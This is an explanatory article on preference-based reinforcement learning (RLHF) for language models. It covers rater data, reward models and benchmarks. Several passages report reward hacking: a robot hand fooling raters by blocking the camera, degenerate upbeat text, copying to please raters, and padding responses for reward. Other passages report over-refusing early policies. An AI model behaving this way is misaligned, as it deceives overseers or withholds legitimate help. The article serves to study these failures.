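# Preference-based reinforcement learning for dialogue and text-generation models

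## What is trained, and why people's preferences are the signal

Preference-based reinforcement learning fine-tunes a language model on judgements about its own output. Raters see two or more responses to the same request and pick the best. A second model learns to predict their choices by scoring each response, and the language model then learns to write responses that score highly. This is commonly called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It became widely known through ChatGPT, which OpenAI released at the end of 2022, and is now one part of post-training, the series of steps that turns a raw language model into a usable assistant.

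### From next tokens to whole responses

A language model works on tokens: words, pieces of words and punctuation marks. Given a stretch of text, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. GPT-2, the OpenAI model behind the first large experiments with this method on text, has 50,257 tokens to choose from. The software draws one of them at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text, until a stop marker comes up. The probability of a whole response is therefore a product:

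p(response | prompt) = p(token 1 | prompt) × p(token 2 | prompt, token 1) × …

A model that only predicts the next token still determines a probability for every response it could give. In reinforcement learning, a rule that assigns such probabilities is called a "policy", and in this field the policy is the language model being trained.

Pretraining sets the model's next-token probabilities. Developers adjust the model to minimise the average of −log p(next token) over an enormous body of text, which is equivalent to making the text people wrote as probable as possible. The resulting model is very good at continuing documents, which isn't quite the same as answering questions. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) gives the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model names George W. Bush,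 then continues with an executive order about faith-based organisations, a deadline in a gambling law and some calendar facts about 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which was post-trained from the same base model, answers in two sentences.

Instruction tuning, also called supervised fine-tuning (SFT), keeps the pretraining objective but changes the training text to instructions paired with good example responses. The model learns to predict each response token by token, which teaches it the question-and-answer format and a fair amount of an assistant's manner.

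Instruction tuning, however, treats every example as something to copy. Each training step makes the example response more probable and, because probabilities must add up to one, makes the alternatives less probable as a group. But the objective doesn't rank the alternatives by how bad they are. Suppose the example response says that an adult may take up to four tablets a day. "No more than four a day" and "up to forty a day" both depart from that wording, and the objective has no term that marks the second as worse. According to Lambert, instruction tuning is a per-token update towards specific text, whereas RLHF works on the whole response and also shows the model what to avoid.

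A second gap is that during instruction tuning the model always predicts the next token of a text that somebody else wrote well, while in use it continues from its own text, including its mistakes. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, argued that supervised training alone cannot correct the mistakes that appear at that point. As one baseline, they trained GPT-2 to imitate human-written summaries of news articles and Reddit posts. It paraphrased fluently but inaccurately, swapping names or merging separate sentences into false ones. When the researchers checked 30 summaries of each kind, they found 19 of the news summaries and 8 of the Reddit ones accurate. A stronger model than GPT-2 would do much better on this test, but the gap between training and use exists at any model size.

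### Why ask people to compare

To train a model on the quality of its responses, a developer needs a score for each response. A program would be the easiest source, and a few lines of code can check some requirements, such as whether every sentence of a poem starts with the letter g. But nobody knows how to write a program that measures how good a reply is. Earlier work on summaries used ROUGE, which measures how many words and phrases a summary shares with a human-written one. ROUGE can therefore score a false summary that reuses the right phrases above a true one that uses different words.

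The difficulty isn't special to language. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips. Anyone can recognize a backflip, but it is hard to write a formula for one in terms of joint angles and speeds. OpenAI's accompanying post, *Learning from human preferences* (2017), describes an attempt. After two hours, the team had a reward that multiplied the speed of backward rotation by a bonus for height and some smaller terms. The robot did flip, but less elegantly than a version that had learned from about 900 human choices between pairs of video clips, which took a rater under an hour.

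A developer could instead ask people to write ideal responses or to give each response a mark. Writing is slow and expensive, and for many qualities there is no single ideal text. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) give safety, politeness, tone and creativity as examples in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians that shares its title with Lambert's book. They observe that people often find it much easier to compare two candidates than to compose the ideal answer. Their running example is a real preference pair, meaning two responses to one prompt with a label for the better one. The prompt asked whether the model knew who the South African president was. One response was "Jacob Zuma", and the other named Cyril Ramaphosa, adding that office-holders change and the user should check a recent source. The rater preferred the second, a choice someone can make in seconds without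 being able to draft either reply.

Scores out of ten can be more informative than choices, but Ziegler and colleagues started with scores and abandoned them. Careful raters used the scale differently, so their scores had to be rescaled before pooling. If most scores were 7 or 8, a careless rater could give only 7s and 8s and still pass the quality checks. Scores also drifted during training because raters adjusted their idea of a 7 as the output improved. Christiano and colleagues likewise found that people gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores.

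A comparison is only relative, so if both responses are wrong, the label records which one was less wrong. Comparing responses is also still difficult, even though it is easier than the alternatives. When Ziegler and colleagues picked the best of four texts themselves, they agreed with one another only about 60% of the time, compared with 25% expected by chance. Agreement involving the hired raters was between 38% and 46%.

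### Generation as reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a system tries actions, receives a numerical reward and adjusts itself to earn more of it. In a textbook problem, such as balancing a pole on a moving cart, each action changes the situation that the system faces next, and reward arrives at every step. Text generation fits a much simpler mould. The prompt is the state, the entire response is the action, and one reward arrives at the end, for the response as a whole. The next prompt then comes from a dataset and has nothing to do with what the model just wrote. (Conversations over several turns strain this picture.)

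People cannot assign all of those rewards themselves because there are too many. In the experiments of Ziegler and colleagues, each policy produced 2 million responses during training, while the largest set of human judgements numbered 60,000. A reward model therefore learns from the human comparisons and scores everything else. It is usually a copy of the language model with a new final layer that outputs a single number.

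The reward model is a stand-in for human raters, and it is reliable only for responses similar to those they judged. Training therefore keeps a frozen copy of the starting model, called the reference model, and penalises the policy for moving away from it. The penalty measures distance by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the logarithm of the ratio of a response's probability under the policy to its probability under the reference model, averaged over responses the policy generates. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

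Two possible responses are enough to see how it behaves. Say the reference model gives A and B a probability of 0.5 each, and training moves the policy to 0.9 and 0.1. Then

KL = 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.53 − 0.16 = 0.37 nats.

If the policy moves on to writing A every time, the divergence rises to ln 2, about 0.69 nats, its maximum in that direction. If the reference model had given A only one chance in a hundred, a policy that always writes A would have a divergence of ln 100, about 4.6 nats. Favouring one ordinary response over another therefore adds much less divergence than insisting on something the reference model would almost never write. Ziegler and colleagues allowed their policy for cheerful prose a divergence of 10 nats. That makes its typical continuation about 22,000 times as probable as it was under the reference model, which over 24 tokens is a factor of roughly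 one and a half per token.

When the researchers removed the penalty and rewarded the policy only for a high score from an automatic sentiment scorer, it produced ungrammatical strings of upbeat words, including "easily easily easily!" In another run, a bug flipped the signs of the reward and the penalty, so that the policy was trained toward the lowest score while staying close to natural language. Raters had been instructed to reject sexually explicit text, so the model wrote it fluently from any innocent opening. The researchers were asleep and discovered the problem only after the run had finished.

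The last term, on-policy data, means responses sampled from the current version of the model being trained. Lambert notes that for preference data the term is often used more loosely, to mean responses from a closely related model, such as the previous checkpoint. On-policy data matters because the model changes as it learns, and comparisons between its old responses may be of little use for judging its new ones.

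RLHF has three stages. Developers first instruction-tune a pretrained model so that it gives usable responses. Next, they collect comparisons between its responses and train a reward model on them. Finally, they train the policy by reinforcement learning to raise the reward model's score, while the KL penalty keeps it close to the instruction-tuned model. According to Lambert, the recipe of the InstructGPT period, around 2022, used about 10,000 example responses, 100,000 comparisons and another 100,000 prompts for the last stage. Current recipes use many more rounds of training and add rewards for answers that a program can verify, especially in mathematics.

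### From simulated robots to summaries

Researchers had long trained systems on human ratings before 2017, but mostly on small problems. Christiano and colleagues, at OpenAI and DeepMind, made the approach work with deep neural networks while keeping the amount of human time manageable. Their raters watched pairs of clips one to two seconds long and chose the better one, typically in three to five seconds. The researchers trained a reward model on these choices while training the policy against that model. They stress in the published version of the paper that this separates learning the goal from learning the behaviour. Because of this separation, they needed human feedback on only about 0.1% of the system's interactions with its environment.

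On eight simulated robotics tasks, policies trained on 700 comparisons from human raters instead of the true reward did nearly as well as policies trained on that reward. Results were more mixed on seven Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons each. In Q*bert, the policy never got past the first level. In the driving game Enduro, it outperformed a policy trained the same way on the real score, because raters gave credit for any progress towards overtaking a car and the score did not.

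Two failures from this work recur with language models. In the first, the comparisons captured only part of the goal. When they all came from the beginning of training, a Pong player sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to endless identical rallies. In the second, raters couldn't see enough to judge the behavior correctly. OpenAI describes a robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object but instead moved between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. Adding thick lines to the image to help raters judge depth fixed this problem.

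Ziegler and colleagues applied the method to pretrained language models, using a GPT-2 with 774 million parameters. In two of their tasks, the model had to continue a passage from a book in a particular style, cheerful in one and vividly descriptive in the other. With 5,000 human judgements, each a choice of the best of four continuations, raters preferred the trained model to the original 88% of the time for cheerfulness and 86% for description. Using four times as many judgements brought no clear improvement. Raters also preferred the cheerful model 77% of the time to one trained on an automatic sentiment classifier built from Amazon reviews, which is decent evidence that human judgements contained information that the classifier lacked.

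Summarisation needed more judgements than the style tasks, 60,000 in total, and they had to be on-policy, meaning collected on samples from the model as it trained. Raters preferred the policy trained this way about two times in three over one trained only on comparisons of the original model's outputs. For the style tasks, the timing made no difference. Raters also preferred the model's summaries to human-written ones in 96% of cases for Reddit posts and 84% for news.

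The model copied whole sentences from the source 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% of the time on news articles. It showed some skill in skipping greetings and other preamble, though the untrained GPT-2 skipped those too. Raters slightly preferred a crude baseline that copied the first three sentences of every text.

The rating instructions partly explain why the model learned to copy. They told raters to mark down a summary for information absent from the source and didn't mention copying. GPT-2 copied occasionally from the start, those summaries were accurate, and the reward model learned to favour them. Copying did make summaries more accurate. The researchers judged 29 of 30 news summaries and 26 of 30 Reddit summaries accurate, far more than for the imitation-trained model. But accuracy can't explain why raters also ranked copied sentences above the human-written summaries, which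 the researchers found accurate and better at conveying the overall message. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT-2 from human preferences* (2019) attributes this to raters wanting to work quickly, since spotting a copied sentence is much faster than checking a paraphrase against an article. The habit was hard to catch because judgements had to come back within about half an hour to feed the running training job, and quality checks lagged behind.

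So the training had worked, in the sense that the policy gave the raters what they rewarded. The problem was in the raters' judgements, so OpenAI focused on improving those next. For the follow-up, *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, it hired a few contractors on flat hourly pay.

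## Collecting preference judgements

A comparison starts with a prompt, which developers either pay raters to write or take from people's existing conversations with chatbots. For the large open dataset *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), Wang, Zeng and colleagues at NVIDIA sampled prompts from two public collections of such conversations, ShareGPT and WildChat-1M. Two different models from a pool of 17 then answered each prompt.

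Raters read the conversation so far and both responses, then pick one of six scores, from −3 (response 1 is much better) to +3 (response 2 is much better). The scale has no zero, so undecided raters have to favor one response, although they can reject a pair as invalid. They write a sentence or two explaining their choice. They may search the web to check facts but may not ask a language model.

Three to five people score each pair independently. The researchers then average the three scores closest to one another and round the result to get a single label. For example, if five raters give +2, +2, +1, −1 and −3, the researchers average the first three to get 1.67 and store the label +2. The two raters who preferred response 1 have no effect on the label. If the three closest scores are more than two points apart, the researchers drop the pair.

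Other projects use other formats. Lambert distinguishes rankings, which compare responses, from ratings, which score each response on its own. Ratings can also be turned into pairs. UltraFeedback, a dataset rated by GPT-4, pairs the best-rated response to each prompt with a random lower-rated one. Some pairs don't need a rater. For example, a developer can ask a model for one poem in which every sentence starts with g and another without that rule, then label the first as the better answer to the stricter request. Reward-model training often keeps only which response won, so much of the detail in these formats never reaches the policy.

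### Anthropic's helpful and harmless dialogues

Anthropic built one of the first preference datasets for a general assistant, described in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022). Crowdworkers held open-ended conversations with 52-billion-parameter models. At each of the model's turns, the worker chose between two replies, and the conversation continued from the chosen one. A typical conversation yielded about four comparisons.

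Workers marked the strength of each preference on an eight-point scale. They were instructed to click near the middle if both replies were equally good or both had serious problems. The researchers discarded preferences of the weakest strength and weighted the rest equally.

In this set-up, the person who writes the prompt also judges the reply. Lambert relays the researcher John Schulman's question about whether different people should do the two tasks, since someone who has just stated an opinion may favour the reply that agrees with it. But splitting the roles would make live conversations like these impractical.

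Anthropic ran two versions of the task. In the first, workers asked for help with anything that can be done in text and chose the more helpful and honest reply. In the second, red-teaming, they tried to provoke the model into abuse or into helping with something like a bank robbery, and chose the *more harmful* reply. The approximate numbers of comparisons were:

| Where the replies came from | Helpfulness | Red-teaming |
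|---|---|---|
| The initial model | 44,000 | 42,000 |
| The initial model, with an early reward model choosing from several samples (usually 16) | 52,000 | 2,000 |
| RLHF models, updated roughly weekly for five weeks | 22,000 | none |

Asking annotators to choose the more harmful reply caused problems in training. Training treated the other reply as the better one, but each conversation had continued from the more harmful reply, so after the first turn the data contained few examples of thoughtful answers to harmful requests. A flat "I can't answer that" was probably enough to score well. Some early policies told users to seek therapy at any sign of displeasure.

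Bai and colleagues had wanted a model that would explain why a request was harmful and perhaps talk the person out of it. They partly fixed the problem by using more helpfulness prompts in training, and they advised others to have raters mainly choose the better reply. But that instruction confused some workers in early trials, who made mistakes when they had to provoke harmful behaviour while picking the least harmful reply.

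The researchers mostly let workers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, hoping that a varied crowd would make up for the lack of checking. They were firmer about honesty, warning in the detailed instructions that the model invents facts and that workers should be very suspicious of any web link. Even so, workers often preferred replies containing links that didn't work. The researchers hadn't expected much fact-checking, but clicking a link is about the easiest check there is. A reward model trained on those choices may learn to give higher scores to replies with invented links.

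### How far raters agree

Anthropic's researchers compared their own labels with the crowdworkers' on about 320 pairs and found about 63% agreement, where chance would give 50%. They suspected that the sample was unusually poor. OpenAI reported higher agreement for InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, for which it hired about 40 contractors after a screening test. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) gives an agreement rate of 72.6% for the contractors who labelled the training data and 77.3% for a separate group who didn't.

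Anthropic chose its regular workers mainly for the quality of their writing. Label quality is usually checked by including questions with known answers, but Bai and colleagues found this hard to adapt to free conversation. When workers reviewed one another's choices, those who often raised difficult topics tended to get lower agreement scores, because the two replies were harder to tell apart. Filtering by these scores would have removed some of the most useful conversations.

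An agreement rate by itself can't show why people disagree. Suppose every pair has a truly better reply and each rater independently finds it with probability q. Two raters then agree with probability

q² + (1 − q)²,

which comes to about 63% when q is three quarters. But the same number appears if nobody makes mistakes and three quarters of people honestly prefer one reply while the rest prefer the other. More careful raters would help in the first case and make no difference in the second. Unclear instructions are a third possibility, because two careful people can apply different standards without knowing it.

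HelpSteer3-Preference has a weighted kappa of 0.89. Weighted kappa is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, and it counts wide disagreements more heavily than narrow ones. For a two-way choice, 63% agreement would be a kappa of about 0.26. But the comparison isn't fair, because the 0.89 covers only the labels left after NVIDIA's researchers removed outlying scores and contested pairs.

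Wang and colleagues interpret a large disagreement between raters as a sign that the task was too subjective or that raters had missed something important. Dropping the pair makes sense if raters missed something, but if the task was subjective, it removes the cases where people want different things, so the reward model cannot learn that preferences differ.

The strength of a recorded preference may depend on who organises the rating. NVIDIA used the data company Scale AI for its general, science and coding prompts, and those scores cluster around −2 and +2. The company Translated handled the prompts in other languages, and its scores cluster around zero. Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale AI may have trained its raters to be decisive. Alternatively, the multilingual prompts may have been easier, so that the responses differed less in quality.

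### Which pairs are worth labelling

Old comparisons become less useful as a policy improves, so Anthropic had workers compare replies from its newest RLHF models and retrained the reward model on the old and new comparisons together. It used several versions of the model at once because RLHF tends to make a single model's replies less varied.

To test whether the newer data was better or just more plentiful, Bai and colleagues trained two policies on equal amounts of helpfulness data. One used about 44,000 comparisons of the initial model's replies. The other used about 15,000 from each of the three sources in the table above. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second policy. This is good evidence for labelling replies from stronger models but weaker evidence for on-policy data, because a third of the mixture consisted of samples from the initial model, selected by a reward model. The workers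 had probably also improved as the project went on.

A developer can save more labels by choosing which responses to compare for each prompt. Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, had 30 open-weight models answer every prompt. A reward model estimated a score r for each response, along with an uncertainty σ, which is the spread among several small networks making the same prediction. One of their selection methods, DeltaUCB, picks the pair with the largest value of

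(r₁ + βσ₁) − (r₂ − βσ₂),

where β sets how much the uncertainty counts. This is the gap in quality if the first response is as good as it plausibly could be and the second as bad. Say β is 1 and three responses score 2.0 ± 0.2, 1.8 ± 0.2 and 0.5 ± 1.0. Comparing the first with the second gives 2.2 − 1.6 = 0.6, while comparing the first with the third gives 2.2 + 0.5 = 2.7, so the method sends the first and third for labelling. After each batch of labels, the researchers retrained the reward model and repeated the process. A second method, DRTS, also looks for large gaps but works with randomly drawn plausible scores.

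The researchers used the pairs to train an 8-billion-parameter model by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which adjusts the policy without a separate reward model. Training on 5,000 to 10,000 pairs selected by either DeltaUCB or DRTS gave better average results on four benchmarks than training on 60,000 randomly chosen pairs. The model's average score before this training was 0.506. Training on the full set of prompts raised it by 0.046 with random pairs, 0.120 with DeltaUCB and 0.127 with DRTS. Reward models benefited less from active selection and needed about 40,000 selected pairs to match the results from the complete dataset without it.

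Older selection methods, designed to find the best response or to reduce uncertainty, did worse than random choice in the DPO test, with gains of 0.016 to 0.023. Melikidze and colleagues found that two of these methods often paired strong responses with each other, and a label on two responses of nearly equal quality provides little training signal.

One baseline needs no labels. It pairs a response from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with one from a 0.6-billion-parameter model and treats the larger model's response as the better one. With DPO, it gained 0.137, more than either new method. But reward models trained on these pairs did far worse than those trained on random pairs, and the policy results were much worse under two other training algorithms.

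About half of DRTS's average gain comes from a single benchmark, AlpacaEval 2, on which a language model replaces human judges. A language model also produced the labels, scoring every response from 1 to 5 on truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and instruction-following. So the experiment doesn't show how many *human* labels the method would save. I expect wide gaps to be easier for people to judge too, but noisier labels could slow the selection down. Generating 30 responses to every prompt also takes a lot of computing.

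### Labels from a language model

Language models have been used as raters since Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022), which kept human labels for helpfulness but took harmlessness labels from a model. Google's *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023) compared AI labels with human ones while keeping the rest of the training nearly the same.

The researchers' prompt describes the task, shows the text and two candidate responses, and ends with "Preferred Response=". They take the probabilities the labelling model gives to the tokens "1" and "2" and rescale them to add up to one. In the best version for summaries, the model first writes out its reasoning about the two candidates, and the researchers add this reasoning to the prompt before asking for the choice.

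The order of the candidates affects which one the labelling model prefers, so the researchers query it twice, swapping the order the second time. If response A gets a probability of 0.8 when it comes first and 0.4 when it comes second, its label is the average, 0.6. The reward model trains on that fraction, which preserves some of the labeller's uncertainty. Swapping matters most for small models. The smallest labeller, PaLM 2 XS, chose the same position both times in 56% of cases, compared with 18% for the largest.

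On summaries, the largest model's labels matched the human choice 78% of the time, and the smallest model's 63%. Lee and colleagues compared the 78% with an estimate of 73–77% for agreement between people on the same dataset. The comparison may favour the model, because they tested it only on pairs where the human rater had been confident. For dialogue, the best prompts reached 69% agreement with human choices on helpfulness and 72% on harmlessness.

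The researchers then trained small policies on each kind of label and had people judge the results:

| | AI labels | Human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries: preferred to a model fine-tuned on Reddit users' own summaries | 71% | 73% |
| The same, adjusted for length | 59% | 61% |
| Helpful dialogue: preferred to the instruction-tuned model | 63% | 64% |
| The same, adjusted for length | 61% | 61% |
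| Harmless replies (instruction-tuned model: 64%) | 88% | 76% |

In direct comparisons on summaries and helpful dialogue, people liked the two kinds of policy about equally. The length adjustment estimates what the preference would be if both responses were equally long. On summaries, it removes about half of each kind's advantage over the fine-tuned model.

The dialogue results are weaker evidence about human judgement in general than they seem, because the human labels were Anthropic's. AI feedback matched crowdworkers who agreed with Anthropic's own researchers only about 63% of the time. The large win on harmlessness was against the red-teaming data, which had the faults already described. The evaluators also marked replies only as harmless or harmful, so an unhelpful refusal could count as a success.

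A stronger argument for AI labels is that they are cheaper. Lee and colleagues estimated that an AI label costs about 6 cents per comparison, less than a tenth of the cost of a human label. On summarization, adding AI labels to the human ones did not improve results.

They also dropped the comparisons and had PaLM 2 XS rate each response from 1 to 10 during training. The reward was the probability-weighted average of the ratings. People preferred the resulting policy's summaries 60% of the time to those of a policy trained with a reward model built from the same labeller's comparisons, or 56% after adjusting for length. Direct ratings also avoid the problem of a reward model going out of date as the policy changes.

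Later evidence shows some limits to using language models as labellers. Wang and colleagues point out that GPT-4, a common labeller, scored 86% on RewardBench, which tests whether a model can pick the better response, when the best reward models exceeded 95%, though they also consider the benchmark flawed. GPT-4 tends to prefer its own responses and those of models trained to write like it, and models trained on its labels can learn that preference. In 2025, Wang and colleagues knew of no evidence on how well language models could replace expert raters in specialist work, and they noted that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still hiring experts to annotate data.

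### What developers publish

NVIDIA paid for expert judgement in its latest release, HelpSteer3-Preference. The earlier HelpSteer2-Preference (2024) had 9,125 pairs, all in English and without coding tasks. HelpSteer3-Preference has 40,476, of which about 22% are coding tasks, 20% are in 13 languages other than English and 12% are in science, engineering and mathematics. More than 6,400 raters from 77 countries and regions took part. Science raters needed a relevant degree. Coding raters needed work experience in software, and their instructions included checking whether the code had enough comments and followed an established style. Anyone may use the data commercially, but the responses come from models that were popular in August 2024, so they are far from on-policy for a developer training a model now.

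The companies behind the best-known assistants publish much less. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of what developers disclose about their training data, reports that Anthropic released about 160,000 pairs from the 2022 project. Anthropic mentioned adding some non-English feedback for Claude 2, but the survey found no figures for the size of any later collection. According to Lambert, as of 2026 no open model has come with both its full human preference data and the methods used to collect it.

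The default terms of commercial contracts for preference data often prohibit the buyer from releasing what it makes with the data. Lambert describes a small contract as costing around $500,000 and running for about six weeks, with weekly deliveries. Buyers tend to discard more of the early batches, while they and the vendor are still working out the instructions. They hope to see the model improving by the fourth or fifth week, but some teams reach the end of the contract still collecting comparisons from models they don't trust.

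## How a reward model turns comparisons into scores

Most developers turn preference labels into scores with a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking items from paired comparisons.

### The Bradley–Terry model

The model gives every response a positive strength p. The probability that response A beats response B is A's share of their combined strength:

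P(A beats B) = p(A) / (p(A) + p(B))

A response three times as strong as its rival wins three comparisons out of four. A neural network can output any number, positive or negative, so researchers write the strength as p = e^r and let the network produce the score r. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by the strength of A leaves

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

This is the logistic function of the difference in scores, an S-shaped curve that equals 0.5 when the scores are equal.

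In *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026) derive the same formula from a theory of choice previously used to study how people travel around cities. In this theory, a rater perceives each response's true score plus random noise and picks the response that seems better. If the noise is independent for the two responses and has a standard Gumbel distribution (a lopsided bell curve), the result is exactly the logistic formula. The derivation assumes that each response has one true score, the same for everybody, and that raters disagree only because of noise.

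Training adjusts the network to make the raters' actual choices probable. For each pair,

loss = −ln P(chosen beats rejected)

Suppose the model scores A at 1.2 and B at 0.4. The difference is 0.8, so the model gives A a 0.69 probability of winning. If the rater chose A, the loss is −ln 0.69 = 0.37. If the rater chose B, it is −ln 0.31 = 1.17, and training reduces it by lowering A's score and raising B's. The size of the loss gradient for each score equals the probability the model gave to the outcome that didn't happen, which is 0.31 in the first case and 0.69 in the second. A pair that the model already predicts correctly and confidently therefore changes it very little, while a wrongly labelled pair can change it a lot in the wrong direction. If many raters judge the same pair and 69% choose A, the gradients cancel out at a difference of 0.8.

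The probability and loss depend only on the difference between two scores, so scores of 101.2 and 100.4 would give the same result as any other pair with a difference of 0.8. The scores therefore have no absolute zero, and a positive score doesn't mean that a response is good. Raters also compare only responses to the same prompt, so adding five points to the score of every response to one prompt would leave the loss unchanged. According to Zeng and colleagues, fixing the score of one reference response is enough to determine the rest. Liu, Shi and Sun suggest either using a similar convention or reading the scores only as rankings.

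### Building and training the scorer

A language model turns each token into a long list of numbers that represents the token and everything before it, so the list for the last token covers the whole prompt and response. This list has 1,280 entries in GPT-2 large and 12,288 in GPT-3. The reward model's new final layer multiplies each entry by a weight and adds the results to get the score. In practice, developers train the whole network, but Liu, Shi and Sun point out that training only those weights would be logistic regression, a standard statistical method, on the difference between the two responses' lists.

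At each training step, the software runs the network on a batch of prompts, once with the chosen response and once with the rejected one. It subtracts the rejected response's score from the chosen response's score, computes the loss from the difference and changes the weights slightly to reduce it. Most developers go through the data only once, because a second pass can lead the model to memorise particular pairs.

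InstructGPT's raters ranked K responses to each prompt, which gives K(K−1)/2 pairs, or six pairs for four responses. Lambert explains that the team put all the pairs from one prompt in the same batch and averaged their losses, because the model could otherwise overfit to the prompts. The ranking can also be treated as a series of choices, first the best of all K responses, then the best of those left, and so on.

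For Llama 2, Meta tried to account for the strength of each preference by subtracting a margin from the score difference before computing the loss. In Lambert's example, a rater gives one response 5 out of 5 and the other 2, so the margin is 3. The earlier score difference of 0.8 would then produce a loss of 2.3 instead of 0.37, and training would push the scores much further apart. Meta dropped the margin for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing improvements at larger scale.

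For problems with a right answer, developers can train on correctness instead of preference. An outcome reward model predicts at each token whether the solution is correct, and a process reward model scores each step of the reasoning.

### Writing a critique before choosing

A generative reward model keeps the language model's ordinary output layer. It reads the prompt and both responses, writes a critique, and then picks A or B. Some versions rate a single response instead. The simplest kind needs no training, only a prompt like the one Lee and colleagues gave their labelling models.

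Developers can also train the model to judge. *EnGRICH* (2026) compared several ways to do this, including instruction tuning, DPO and the reinforcement-learning algorithm GRPO. Instruction tuning needs example critiques to imitate. With reinforcement learning, the model can write several critiques of the same pair and receive a reward for those that end in the human rater's choice. But with only two options, a random verdict is right half the time, so this reward can reinforce a critique whose reasons are wrong.

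EnGRICH checks a critique's reasons against the explanations that raters wrote for HelpSteer3. GPT-5.5 turns each explanation into a checklist of points and matches the critique's claims to it. The score is 2M/(a + h), where M is the number of matching claims, a is the number of claims in the critique, and h is the number of points on the checklist. A critique with five claims, three of which match a four-point checklist, scores 6/9, or 0.67. Because a language model both writes the checklist and does the matching, the test measures agreement with people's reasons only indirectly.

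Writing a critique takes more computation than producing a score, because a generative model writes token by token, while a scalar model, which outputs one number, processes the finished text in a single pass. At 300 tokens each, critiques of the 2 million responses in one of Ziegler and colleagues' training runs would total 600 million tokens. A model that chooses between two responses needs 120 judgements to compare 16 responses in every possible pairing, while a scalar model needs only 16 scores.

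In return, developers can read the verdict and adjust the judge by changing its instructions. Writing out the reasoning should also help when a response is hard to check, as in mathematics, though test results are mixed.

### Testing reward models

Reward-model benchmarks measure how often a model gives its highest score to the response already known to be best. *RewardBench* (2024) used pairs of responses in chat, reasoning and safety. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) made the task harder by usually giving one good response and three bad ones, which lowers the score for random guessing from 50% to 25%. About 70% of its 1,865 prompts are previously unreleased requests from real users. Leading models scored about 20 points lower on it than on the original.

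The researchers used a different method to produce wrong answers in each of the six domains. For factuality, they asked some models to insert subtle errors and kept a response only if two language models agreed on whether it was accurate. For precise instructions, such as answering without the letter u, a program checked whether the response complied.

The sixth domain, Ties, contains questions with several equally good answers. If the question asks for a colour of the rainbow, a reward model might score "red" at 3, "green" at 1 and "brown" at 0.5. Both right answers rank above the wrong one, but the gap between "red" and "green" is four times the gap between "green" and "brown". A policy trained on these scores would learn to favour "red" more strongly than it learned to avoid "brown". Part of the Ties score therefore depends on whether the gap between right and wrong answers is larger than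 the spread among the right ones.

These are some of the results from June 2025, in per cent:

| Reward model | Kind | Average | Factuality | Precise instructions | Mathematics | Focus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 8 billion parameters | Scalar | 84.1 | 84.6 | 66.3 | 77.6 | 98.4 |
| LMUnit, 72 billion | Language-model judge | 82.1 | 87.2 | 54.4 | 72.7 | 96.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Language-model judge | 79.5 | 75.5 | 61.9 | 89.8 | 80.5 |
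| Claude Opus 4 | Language-model judge | 76.5 | 82.7 | 41.9 | 74.9 | 86.2 |

Focus tests whether a reward model can tell an on-topic answer from an off-topic one. A small scalar model had the highest average, a good result given how much cheaper it is to run. Gemini's lead in mathematics fits the idea that reasoning before scoring helps, but Claude Opus 4 did worse than the scalar model there. The judges also differ from the scalar model in size and training, so the table can't isolate the effect of writing a critique.

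Both general-purpose judges are now old, and newer ones may well do better. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) still uses the benchmark, but without the Ties domain. *R-Align* (2026) reports a score of 87.9 for Qwen3-14B, but that is for choosing between two responses, so it doesn't belong in the same ranking.

### Does a better test score mean a better policy?

Malik and colleagues checked this for two uses of a reward model. The first was best-of-n, in which the reward model picks one of n samples and the policy doesn't change. They generated 16 responses to each prompt from seven existing benchmarks and had 113 reward models choose among them. A reward model's RewardBench 2 score correlated strongly (0.87) with the quality of its choices.

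The second was reinforcement learning with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common training algorithm. The researchers trained the instruction-tuned Tülu 3 8B with 17 different reward models. Very weak reward models produced weaker policies, but those scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good policies, as long as the reward model suited the policy being trained.

The reward model's origin mattered more. Some of the top scorers started from Llama 3.1 Instruct, which shares a base model with Tülu 3 but had different post-training, and these often failed to improve the policy at all. Results also dropped when the reward model had trained on a different mix of prompts. Malik and colleagues therefore recommend applying a high-scoring reward model's training recipe to one's own model instead of downloading the finished reward model.

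Other studies have also found a weak link between a reward model's benchmark scores and the quality of the policy trained with it. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) reported that among top reward models, higher scores on the original RewardBench went with worse policies. *R-Align* compared two generative reward models with similar results on three benchmarks by using each to train the same 8-billion-parameter policy. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but one policy kept improving while the other's performance collapsed across general questions, science, coding and instruction-following. Two models are a small sample, but they show that similar benchmark scores don't guarantee similarly good policies.

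In *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), researchers at NVIDIA compared reward models of different sizes. The policy trained with the largest, which had 72 billion parameters, scored highest on ArenaHard, a benchmark of difficult chat prompts. It was also about 3% more accurate on a mathematics competition than the policy trained with the 7-billion-parameter reward model. With the smaller reward model, the policy tended to raise its reward by writing longer responses. Better reward models generally scored higher on RewardBench, but a higher score didn't necessarily mean a better policy.

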